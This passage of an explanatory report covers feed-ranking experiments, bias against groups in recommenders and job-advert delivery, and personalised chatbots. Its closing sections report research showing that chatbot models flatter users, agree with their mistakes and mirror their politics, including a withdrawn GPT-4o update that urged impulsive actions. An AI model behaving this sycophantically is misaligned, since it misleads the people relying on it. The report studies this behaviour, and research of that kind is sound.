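The researchers think the accounts people followed explain the result. They asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. About 17.1% of posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with 14.6% in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and fewer by news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists.

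Suppose a woman has used an algorithmic feed for two years and has followed thirty activists she discovered there. If an experiment switches her to a chronological feed, she still gets their posts because she follows them, and her opinions may well stay the same. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the algorithm had never influenced her.

Gauthier and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing the chronological feeds of the two groups that had started without the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched to the algorithm than among those who had not. There had been no such difference before the experiment. The researchers also point to a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook, which cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm, reduced political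 polarisation.

This evidence shows that the algorithm changed whom people followed, and that those accounts then changed their feeds. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to follow the new accounts, so it doesn't show that the accounts caused the change in opinion. People who had already chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older and more likely to have a college education than the other users. The results held up after adjustment for such differences, but the researchers couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees.

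The changes in the feeds don't fit Eli Pariser's account of the filter bubble very well. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%, although it also favoured activists from their own side. An algorithm can influence politics by giving one side more prominence in everyone's feed, without isolating anyone. These results apply to X in 2023, and the company has since changed how it ranks posts.

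### Re-ranking hostile posts

Replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed changes the whole feed at once. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents, and moved these posts up or down in the feed. According to Science Media Centre Spain, 1,256 volunteers took part for ten days.

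People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The Decoder reports that Democrats and Republicans responded in similar ways. The method did not require X's permission, whereas the academics who worked with Meta could test only changes the company had approved.

The result from X is compatible with the earlier results from Facebook and Instagram, though some accounts present them as contradictory. A chronological feed can remove some hostile posts and add others, so it could have no overall effect even if hostile posts do have one. The effect on X was small, and ten days is too short to show whether it would last or grow.

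### Ranking for agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people from opposed groups approve of. One simple version scores each post by its approval rate in the group that likes it less:

| | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Post B | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

If the groups are the same size, a system that counts total approvals puts post A first, while the bridging rule puts post B first. X uses the same principle in Community Notes, the explanations that volunteers add to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who have tended to disagree with each other in the past agree that it is helpful.

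Bridging depends on how the service divides people into groups. A post that Democrats and Republicans both like may still divide younger and older people. Bridging can also favour bland posts and hold back true statements that one side dislikes.

Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2026) compared this rule with two others on a miniature social network (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*). First, nearly 500 people reacted to short posts arguing about political and social topics, which showed how different groups responded to each post. Then about 1,000 others reported their beliefs before and after reading feeds that the researchers assembled from these posts under different rules.

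Ranking by engagement produced feeds that people found interesting, insightful and high-quality, but it tended to leave them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs. Asking users what they liked wouldn't have revealed this problem, because they were happy with the posts that misled them. In the audit of Twitter's feed, by contrast, people didn't particularly want the political tweets that the ranking chose.

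Bridging brought people's beliefs closer together in some cases. The third rule, intelligence-based ranking, promotes posts likely to change people's beliefs in ways that make the group as a whole more accurate. It also worked in some cases, particularly on questions with a factual answer. Agreement and accuracy can conflict, because a group can agree on something false. Neither rule was better on every topic.

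The experiment shows that the choice of rule can matter, but it leaves out much of what happens on a real service. The participants couldn't follow anyone, write posts to suit the new rule or leave for another app. Lorenz-Spreen himself sees little value in an algorithm that improves discussion in theory if people abandon the platform.

### What a null result can rule out

A null result means that an experiment didn't detect an effect, but there may still have been one too small for the sample to reveal. In the X experiment, turning the algorithm off lowered the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by 1.0 percentage point. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3.6 points to a rise of about 1.6. For turning the algorithm on, the interval is a rise of 0.8 to 10.2 points. On this question alone, both results are compatible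 with the share rising by 2 points when the algorithm is turned on and falling by 2 points when it is turned off, which would fully undo the rise.

The combined index pools many questions, so it is much better evidence that turning the algorithm on and turning it off have effects of different sizes. Turning it on moved people 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while turning it off moved them back by at most about 0.03.

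Large experiments can rule out large effects. The 2020 Facebook experiment would have detected it if the ranked feed had been making users several times more hostile to their opponents and three months without the feed were enough to undo this. Popular accounts of filter bubbles often describe effects so large that they should be easy to detect. But a few people could still be strongly affected even when the average effect is small. CSSLab notes that a small group seeks out extreme videos, and we can learn little about them from an experiment with ordinary viewers.

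The length of these experiments also limits what they can show. A small effect might accumulate over ten years, or it might fade quickly, as the effects on podcast listening did once Spotify's experiment ended. Experiments on one platform also don't change what people see and hear elsewhere. Someone who loses their ranked Facebook feed may spend the extra time on another app with a ranked feed, or hear the same stories from relatives.

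Effects that reach everyone are the hardest to detect. Suppose engagement ranking rewards angry headlines, so newspapers write more of them, and the average person's hostility towards the other party rises from 40 to 45 on a 100-point scale. The angry headlines also appear in chronological feeds, in print and in conversation. If researchers then give half the participants in an experiment a chronological feed, they may measure 45 in both groups and report no effect, even though ranking caused a 5-point rise. To detect the rise, they would have to compare whole societies or communities that have different ranking systems but are otherwise alike, and these are hard to find.

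A small experiment can make an effect look larger than it would be if a company changed its ranking for everyone. When a few hundred people on X see fewer hostile posts, the people who write such posts don't notice. If X demoted those posts for all users, some of those people might become more polite, while others might learn to express the same hostility in words the software missed.

### Asking people whether they are in a bubble

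Many studies ask people about their feeds, which is cheaper than running an experiment. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election in 2025. Participants rated statements such as "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs" from "not true at all" to "completely true". The largest group was younger people who knew a lot about how Facebook selects posts but still reported strong confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports what they already believe. The researchers concluded that awareness alone doesn't protect people.

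What people say about their feeds is useful for learning how they experience them, but it is weak evidence of what the algorithm does. Users can't see the posts that Facebook left out, so someone who reports a one-sided feed can't tell whether the software, their friends or their own clicks made it so. Someone with a very one-sided feed may also think it is balanced because they have nothing to compare it with.

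The survey had no comparison group with a different feed, and each person answered it only once. If people with strong confirmation bias also know more about algorithms, that knowledge may not have helped them, or they may have been even more biased before they acquired it. Recruitment was also a problem, because the researchers spread the link through social media and personal contacts, and only 6.8% of the 6,625 people who opened the survey completed it. People willing to answer forty questions about Facebook's influence on politics may already have strong opinions about it.

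## Bias against groups of users and creators

A recommender can improve the average result while serving some groups worse. Suppose a new ranking raises satisfaction by 3 points among the 90% of users who speak a service's main language, but lowers it by 10 points among the rest. The average rises by 1.7 points, so a company that looks only at the average will consider the change a success, without intending the harm or even knowing about it.

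### Four routes to unintended bias

A group can get worse recommendations simply because it supplies less data. MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings often used to test recommenders, comes from 4,331 men and 1,709 women, according to *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025). Training minimises the total error, so when a model can't fit everyone, fitting the men reduces that error more. If all the men would give a film 4 stars and all the women 3, and the model must predict one rating for everyone, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 3.72, which is 0.28 stars off for the men and 0.72 off for the women. A personalised model can correct this as it collects more of a woman's ratings, but until then regularisation pulls its estimates for her towards an average based mostly on men.

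Software that learns from past behaviour can also perpetuate discrimination. If users of a dating app have often turned down dark-skinned people, the software will predict fewer matches for dark-skinned users and show their profiles less, even to people without that prejudice. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the Dutch dating app Breeze was justified in suspecting its own matching algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users, as *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) recounts.

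Other traits can stand in for protected ones, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. For example, the Dutch agency that pays student grants decided whom to check for fraud using a risk profile that considered factors such as students' type of course and how near they lived to their parents. The agency later acknowledged that students with a non-European migration background had received higher risk scores and more home visits, according to the Council of Europe's *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination*. A recommender can make the same kind of inference from a postcode or, as Netflix's critics suspected, from a viewing history.

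Finally, the objective may favour audiences that are cheaper to reach or more likely to respond. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, and set it to reach both men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were, if anything, more likely to click, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. Many advertisers compete to reach young women, which makes it more expensive to show them adverts. Software that maximises showings for a given budget therefore shows the advert to more men.

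### Less accurate recommendations for some users

*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) is mainly about deliberate sabotage, but it also reports how accurate recommenders were before anyone interfered with them. These figures are for one model tested on MovieLens and another tested on music listening from Last.fm:

| Data | Measure (× 100) | Men | Women | Women's score is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
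| Films | Ranking score | 6.06 | 5.87 | 3% |
| Films | Precision | 2.02 | 1.81 | 10% |
| Music | Ranking score | 24.64 | 24.44 | 1% |
| Music | Precision | 10.85 | 9.06 | 16% |

Precision is the share of recommended items that were among the person's hidden choices. The ranking score also depends on the order of the recommended items, and compares each list with the best possible list for that person. On the music data, the same recommendations look almost equally good for men and women by the ranking score, but clearly worse for women by precision. High precision is easier to reach for someone with many hidden choices, so part of the precision gap may reflect how much each group listened. A company that wanted to report a small gap could choose the ranking score.

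Groups of users can also differ in the kind of recommendations they get. In *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) compared the popularity of the music in Last.fm users' histories with the popularity of the music recommended to them. Most of the recommenders they tested intensified popularity bias for women. Those that amplified it less weren't necessarily less accurate.

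Differences in the amount of data can't explain every gap in accuracy. Michael Ekstrand and colleagues (2018) found that the accuracy of film and music recommendations varied with users' age and gender, but the largest groups didn't always get the best recommendations. In 2020, Dominik Kowald and colleagues divided 3,000 Last.fm users into three equal groups by how mainstream their listening was. The least mainstream group got the least accurate predictions. These listeners may have long listening histories, but a collaborative filter has few people with similar tastes to compare them with.

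### Women artists in music recommendation

Creators depend on recommenders for an audience. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed music artists for *Break the Loop* and found that gender fairness was one of the artists' main concerns. The artists wanted recommendations to give women more exposure. The researchers then examined a widely used form of collaborative filtering on two Last.fm datasets, one covering 220,000 users and 12,000 artists.

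About a quarter of the artists in the catalogue were women. On average, the first man appeared at the top of the recommendations and the first woman at position 6 or 7, according to Technology Networks' *Music recommendation algorithms may have built in gender bias*. In a random order, the first woman would have appeared at about position 4, so the shortage of women explains only part of the delay. This comparison ignores how popular each artist was, so it doesn't show that the software underrated women relative to their existing audience.

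Ferraro and colleagues tested a remedy that moved every male artist down the list by a fixed number of positions. With a shift of five, a man in third place would drop behind a woman in seventh. They then simulated listeners who chose from the new list, retrained the recommender on those choices and repeated the process. The simulated listeners played more music by women. In *Music recommendation algorithms exclude female artists but we can change that*, published in The Conversation, the researchers explain that the recommender eventually began to place women higher even before the re-ranking step. The feedback loop that can amplify a small disadvantage had begun to reduce it.

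The simulation assumed that people would accept at least some of the new list's recommendations. Real listeners might skip unfamiliar artists, and the recommender would then learn much less from the change. *It's Not You, It's Me* (2024) extended the work with more re-ranking methods and several models of how users choose. The re-ranking method affected fairness over time more than the choice model did. The earlier result therefore depends less on one guess about behaviour, though all the listeners were still simulated.

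Women's overall share of exposure can also hide differences among women. Some of the few women in the data are highly popular, so a service could meet a target for women's exposure by playing two or three stars more often, without helping new female singers.

### How a neutral job advert reaches mostly men

An employer who sets a job advert to reach all adults doesn't decide which of them will see it. Facebook holds an auction for each space it has to fill. In a simplified version, an advert's value for a particular person is

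value = bid per click × predicted probability of a click

Suppose a garage bids €1 per click to advertise a mechanic's job, and the software predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click. A thousand showings are worth €12 if the viewers are men and €8 if they are women. If rival adverts are worth €10 per thousand showings for everyone, the garage wins every auction to show its advert to a man and loses every auction to show it to a woman, even though men are predicted to be only 1.5 times as likely to click. Real auctions vary from moment to moment, so the skew is rarely this extreme.

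Price alone can have the same effect. If men and women each had a 1% chance of clicking, a thousand showings to either group would be worth €10. But if rivals' adverts were worth €12 per thousand showings to women and €8 to men, the garage would again reach only men.

Researchers began to document skewed advert delivery before regulators acted on it. In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook with identical targeting and budgets. The audience was 90% male for their lumber job adverts and 85% female for their supermarket cashier adverts. In another test, they made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still analyse it. Delivery was still skewed even though nobody could have reacted to the pictures, so Facebook's software was predicting who would respond to them.

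The campaign group Global Witness later got similar results in the UK. Men made up 96% of the people who saw its advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw its advert for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw the advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists.

### The Dutch and French decisions

Global Witness ran further tests in 2022 and 2023 in countries including France and the Netherlands, using real vacancies with neutral pictures and wording. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs usually held by men, and women made up 78.6% for jobs usually held by women, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

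On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta Ireland, which manages Facebook's adverts in Europe, had engaged in prohibited indirect discrimination on the grounds of gender. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The complainants didn't have to show how the algorithm worked, because the Institute accepted their figures on advert delivery as enough to presume discrimination. Meta failed to rebut that presumption, as the complainants' lawyers explain in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps to neutralise any it finds.

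Dotto writes in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had acknowledged that gender can be one of the algorithm's inputs. Meta publicly defended itself by saying that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That rule restricts the employer's choices, but the skew arises afterwards, when Facebook decides who sees the advert.

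Some age groups had also seen the adverts more than others, but the Institute found no age discrimination. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the complainants, described this part of the case in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* in October 2026. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, similarly found on 10 October 2025 that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The body gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the decision in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

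The Dutch decision isn't legally binding, though Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Anadolu Ajansı's account, published a year after the French decision, mentions no change to Facebook's delivery in response to either decision. Both bodies have established that delivery figures from outside a company can support a finding of discrimination, but such a finding doesn't by itself make the company change its software.

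### Recommenders built on language models

A language model may change its recommendations when someone mentions their gender, even if nobody trained it to do so. Auditors can test this by changing only one detail of a request. In 2023, Jizhi Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for songs and films on behalf of fans described by traits such as gender or religion, and compared the answers with neutral ones, given for a fan with no description. The answers for some groups were closer to the neutral ones than the answers for others, as if those groups were the default.

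*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies a similar comparison to people with a real listening history. The model has to recommend ten more artists in response to each of two versions of a prompt, one of which also includes the person's gender, age and country. Apart from random variation, any difference between the two lists must come from those personal details.

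Recommendations can change with a user's stated gender without getting worse. Suppose adding "female" to a woman's prompt replaces four of the ten recommended artists. If she would have liked five artists on either list, the change did her no measurable harm, but if she would have liked only three on the new list, it did. The 2026 audit therefore measures both how fair the recommendations are and how well they match people's later listening. Leaving gender out of the prompt doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model can infer it from the artists in the prompt.

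The audit also scores fairness between individuals and between intersectional groups, which combine traits, such as young women from one country. These scores can conflict. If every man gets a list with five artists he likes, while half the women get nine and the other half get one, the average is five for both sexes. Theresia Veronika Rampisela and colleagues found in *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) that recommendations can be highly fair to groups but very unfair to individuals.

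### Two measures that can disagree

One common measure of fairness to users is the gap in accuracy:

accuracy gap = accuracy for group 1 − accuracy for group 2

A measure of fairness to creators compares exposure with merit:

relative exposure = group's share of exposure ÷ group's share of merit

Exposure might mean plays or time at the top of a list, and merit might mean how many people would like the work. A group with a relative exposure of 1 gets exposure in proportion to its merit.

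Suppose a service has two songs, one by a man and one by a woman. Half of its listeners are women, and everyone likes exactly one of the songs. In case 1, 51% of men and 51% of women like the man's song, but the software can't tell which listeners do, so it plays his song to everyone. In case 2, half of the men and half of the women like each song. The software has enough data to choose correctly for every man, but it chooses at random for women.

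| | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Relative exposure, man's song | Relative exposure, woman's song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 51% | 51% | 1.96 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Case 1 has no accuracy gap, but the woman's song gets no plays. In Case 2, the service treats both artists fairly but serves women listeners badly. Auditors who used only one of the measures would approve one of these services.

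Relative exposure also depends on an estimate of merit. If a company uses past plays as that estimate, it will conclude that an artist who was rarely shown deserved little exposure.

### Correcting for what people had a chance to see

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the estimate of merit. A propensity is the probability that someone saw an item. The software divides the number of likes by this probability, so that likes for rarely seen items count for more:

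| Position of song | Requests | Probability that the listener saw it | Likes | Corrected likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 90% | 45 | 50 |
| 10th | 100 | 10% | 8 | 80 |

The tenth song got far fewer likes but seems to be better. The off-policy correction at YouTube relies on the same idea.

As at YouTube, the correction adds noise. Three fewer likes for the tenth song would have reduced its corrected total to 50 and made the songs look equally good. Engineers can reduce the noise by capping the weights, but a cap brings back some of the original distortion. They also need to know the propensities, which they can estimate by occasionally shuffling the list, although this gives some people a worse order.

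The method corrects only for visibility. It can't help an item that nobody could have seen, because that item has no likes to reweight. If listeners skip songs because women sing them, the corrected figures will reflect that preference more accurately than the uncorrected ones.

### Exposure constraints and their costs

An exposure constraint limits how far a group's exposure may depart from a target, such as its share of merit. In case 1, the service could play the man's song 51% of the time and the woman's 49%. If it still couldn't tell which song each listener preferred, it would choose correctly for about 50% of listeners instead of 51%. If 70% of people preferred the man's song, a proportional split would reduce accuracy from 70% to 58%. The constraint barely reduces accuracy when the songs are nearly tied, which is also when giving one of them all the plays is hardest to justify.

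The service can't divide a single play between two songs, so it has to meet the target over many plays. For a similar reason, De Pasquale and colleagues recommend measuring fairness over time. They also recommend balancing it against engagement rather than requiring every recommendation to be fair. They argue that this can benefit a platform in the long run, for example if fewer creators leave.

Studies often report that correcting such bias does little harm to a system's performance. Ferraro and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that their re-ranking restored balance "without severely affecting performance". LinkedIn tested a constraint on its recruiter search tool, meant to make the top results reflect the mix of men and women among qualified candidates. Sahin Cem Geyik and colleagues (2019) reported that almost three times as many searches met this standard, with no significant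 effect on business measures, and LinkedIn introduced the change for all its recruiters.

Meta has used a similar approach for adverts in the United States. After a settlement with the Justice Department in 2022, it built a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advert with everyone eligible to see it. The system adjusts delivery if the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated race. Meta later extended it to job and credit adverts. Dotto reports that Global Witness objects that Meta has not made the same changes worldwide.

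There is still little evidence on how remedies for bias trade off performance against fairness. Of the 24 tests of remedies that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed, 54% measured only performance, and fewer than a third measured both performance and fairness. Live tests were especially likely to measure only performance. Without both measurements, researchers can't tell how much improving one worsened the other.

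### Could the differences simply reflect taste?

Some differences between groups' recommendations surely reflect taste. If fewer women than men want to be mechanics, an accurate system will show women fewer adverts for mechanics' jobs. Researchers have several ways to check whether taste is enough to explain such differences.

One way to detect bias against a group of creators is to compare recommendations with each person's own history. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) uses bias disparity, the relative change from a group's share of someone's listening to its share of their recommendations. If women make up 30% of a listener's plays but only 21% of the recommendations, the disparity is −0.3. The listener's preference for men can't explain that drop. A disparity of 0 is weaker evidence of fairness, because earlier recommendations may have influenced the history.

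Researchers can also compare adverts for jobs that need the same qualifications. In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where most were women. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a larger share of men than the Instacart advert, while LinkedIn showed no such skew. Differences in qualifications can't explain Facebook's result, though men and women might still have been drawn to different employers.

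Even when groups really do differ in average interest, the difference in exposure may be much larger. Suppose a city has 100,000 men and 100,000 women, and 2% of the men and 1% of the women would like to work as mechanics. An advert for a mechanic's job reaches 9,100 men and 900 women, roughly the split that Global Witness found for stereotypically male jobs. If the software can't identify which men and women are interested, an interested man has a 9.1% chance of seeing the advert and an interested woman has a 0.9% chance. Women in this example are half as likely as men to want the job, but interested women are only about a tenth as likely as interested men to see the advert.

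How much it matters that groups get different recommendations depends on what the system recommends. Showing men and women different films harms no one if the films suit them equally well, and giving everyone the same mix would serve many people worse. But people can't take up a job opportunity if they never see the advert. A critic of Facebook's system quoted in AppleMagazine argued that a group's past lack of interest doesn't justify denying its members an opportunity now, especially a job.

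## Chatbots that adapt to their users

A chatbot can write new material for its user, whereas a feed or an advert auction can only choose among things that somebody has already made. If a man walked out of his sister's wedding, a feed can show him an article defending that decision only if someone has written one. A chatbot can write the defence in seconds and include his own reasons. Chatbots also select, since an answer about careers mentions some jobs and omits others. But the user usually gets a single answer and can't scroll down to see what it left out.

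The simplest way to personalise a chatbot is to keep the earlier conversation in its context, the text the model processes before each reply. If someone mentioned a nut allergy an hour ago, that sentence is still part of the input when they ask for a cake recipe.

Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. Software may condense past chats into a written profile, such as "vegetarian, two children, training as a nurse", and add it to the model's input. It may also store many separate notes and retrieve the few whose embeddings are most similar to that of the new question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that companies disclose little about how their memory features work, so researchers have to test substitutes.

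Training on users' approval changes the model itself, whereas context and memory change only its input. A company collects thumbs-up ratings or similar reactions and trains the model to write replies that earn more of them. Everyone then gets the same new model, so this method adapts it to users as a group, although the model can still learn to treat different kinds of people differently.

### Agreement and political mirroring

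The main worry about all three methods is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Earlier tests mostly used isolated questions. Jain and colleagues instead asked 38 American students to spend two weeks asking GPT-4.1 Mini anything they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student sent an average of 90 queries in one continuous conversation.

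The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, forum users had decided that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's conversation, and with a memory profile condensed from that conversation. If an answer didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong, it counted as agreement. The changes in the table are in percentage points:

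| Model | Agreement without context | Change with conversation | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, a short profile had more effect than the full conversation it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suspect that such instructions may matter more than what the model knows about the user. Some models also became more agreeable after unrelated conversations with no personal details, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because long contexts often made it produce gibberish and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations.

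Mirroring people's politics requires some information about their views, unlike telling them they did nothing wrong. To test for mirroring, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without each student's conversation. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their views.

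The conversation alone made no significant difference. But the models had also guessed each student's politics. When the student rated the guess very accurate, the model's explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views than when the model couldn't infer any politics, as would happen if the student had asked only about statistics homework.

Mirroring is sometimes welcome. A conservative who wants a policy idea may be happy with a conservative one. But someone who wants to understand the options would get a slanted explanation without knowing it, much as in a filter bubble.

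### Profiles that fit and profiles that don't

Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or needs to hear a qualification. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore labelled the claims in their test in advance, for example as invalid or contested. They wrote 3,298 messages to suit 953 invented people and measured inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needed correction. They tested 14 models under 13 conditions, which included these:

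| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then a matching personal conversation | +3.53 |

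The mismatched profile controls for the possibility that any profile would make a model more agreeable, and the technical conversation controls for length. Neither raised agreement, so the matching profile's effect seems to depend on its content. Personal conversations raised agreement a little even when they came from a different invented person.

Putting the 32,000-token technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's own contribution from 6.97 points to 3.87. This conversation slightly lowered agreement, whereas unrelated conversations raised it in three of the models that Jain and colleagues tested. The two teams used different filler text, models and measures, so it is unclear when a conversation's length alone affects agreement.

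The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and up to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The wording of the message was associated with a larger difference. Without any personal context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0% of those that showed a lot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their messages to invite agreement, so these rates don't measure how often real users get bad answers.

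### Irrelevant details and narrower advice

A chatbot can also misuse personal information by bringing it up where it is irrelevant, even if it isn't agreeing with the user. For example, a divorced nurse with back pain who asks how websites encrypt data probably doesn't want the explanation to mention those details.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISK, a test that covers irrelevant personalisation, preference narrowing and sycophancy. The researchers gave 13 models questions with no personal information, with a profile of ten traits, with notes retrieved from past conversations, or with both the profile and the notes. All three scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

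For irrelevant personalisation, another language model rates each answer from 1, for heavy use of irrelevant details, to 5, for none. The researchers then rescale the ratings, so a 2 becomes 25. For narrowing, they use

useful-item recall = useful options in the answer ÷ all options useful to that person

Suppose twelve ways to relax after work would suit a 70-year-old man. If the chatbot doesn't have his profile, it suggests nine of them, for a score of 75. If it does, it suggests only gardening, walking and chess, for a score of 25.

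With both the profile and the notes, average scores fell by 45.9 points for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7 for narrowing and 61.7 for sycophancy. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. GPT-5.4, for example, still scored 86.0 for avoiding irrelevant details, but its useful-item recall fell from 87.4 to 35.1.

The drop in the score for irrelevant details is partly a result of the test's design, because a model with no user profile can't bring up irrelevant details from one and so starts at or near 100. The narrower range of suggestions is harder to dismiss, because that score counts only options that would suit the person. Some people may still prefer three good suggestions to nine.

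Omissions also followed stereotypes. If a chatbot leaves out weight training for 60% of the women it would suit but only 20% of the men, the difference is 40 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found differences of this kind by gender, age and physical health. When they reversed the preferences in some profiles, 94.8% of the answers reversed too. This is strong evidence that the stated preferences drove those answers.

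Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested complete memory systems with 1,700 questions based on the long dialogues of 20 speakers. OP-Bench also scores irrelevance and sycophancy, but it adds a measure of repetition:

repetition score = 1 − average cosine similarity between answers

Suppose a user asks for ideas for a holiday, a birthday present and a free weekend, and the chatbot brings up camping every time. If the three pairs of answers have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the score is only 0.2.

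Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval and 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate system. The memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions, and the models gave the notes more than twice as much weight per token as the question.

In one version of the test in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored irrelevant memories 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for language models. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, for example, stored preferences made party-related words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely. In one setting, the more capable base models did worse, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

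### How approval can reward flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots using people's comparisons of answers. A reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot produce answers that the reward model scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to rewards that are higher for going along with a user's mistake than for correcting it.

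A reward model that only slightly favours agreement can make a chatbot wrongly agree with users much more often. Suppose a chatbot wrongly agrees in 10% of its answers, and the reward model always scores those answers a little higher than the rest. If the software generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a wrongly agreeing answer whenever it generates at least one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With sixteen answers it is 81%.

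Real preference data are less one-sided. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people favoured the more agreeable of two answers by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three large collections of human comparisons, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The results also depended on who was choosing. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for a dataset meant to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

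Many developers also use language models as judges, and a judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. The Meta team asked a model to write a grading guide for "supportiveness", and the guide rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team then trained a small model with guides for 20 such values and with guides for their opposites. On average, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the guides for the original values than with those for their opposites. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

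In the best-known failure, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

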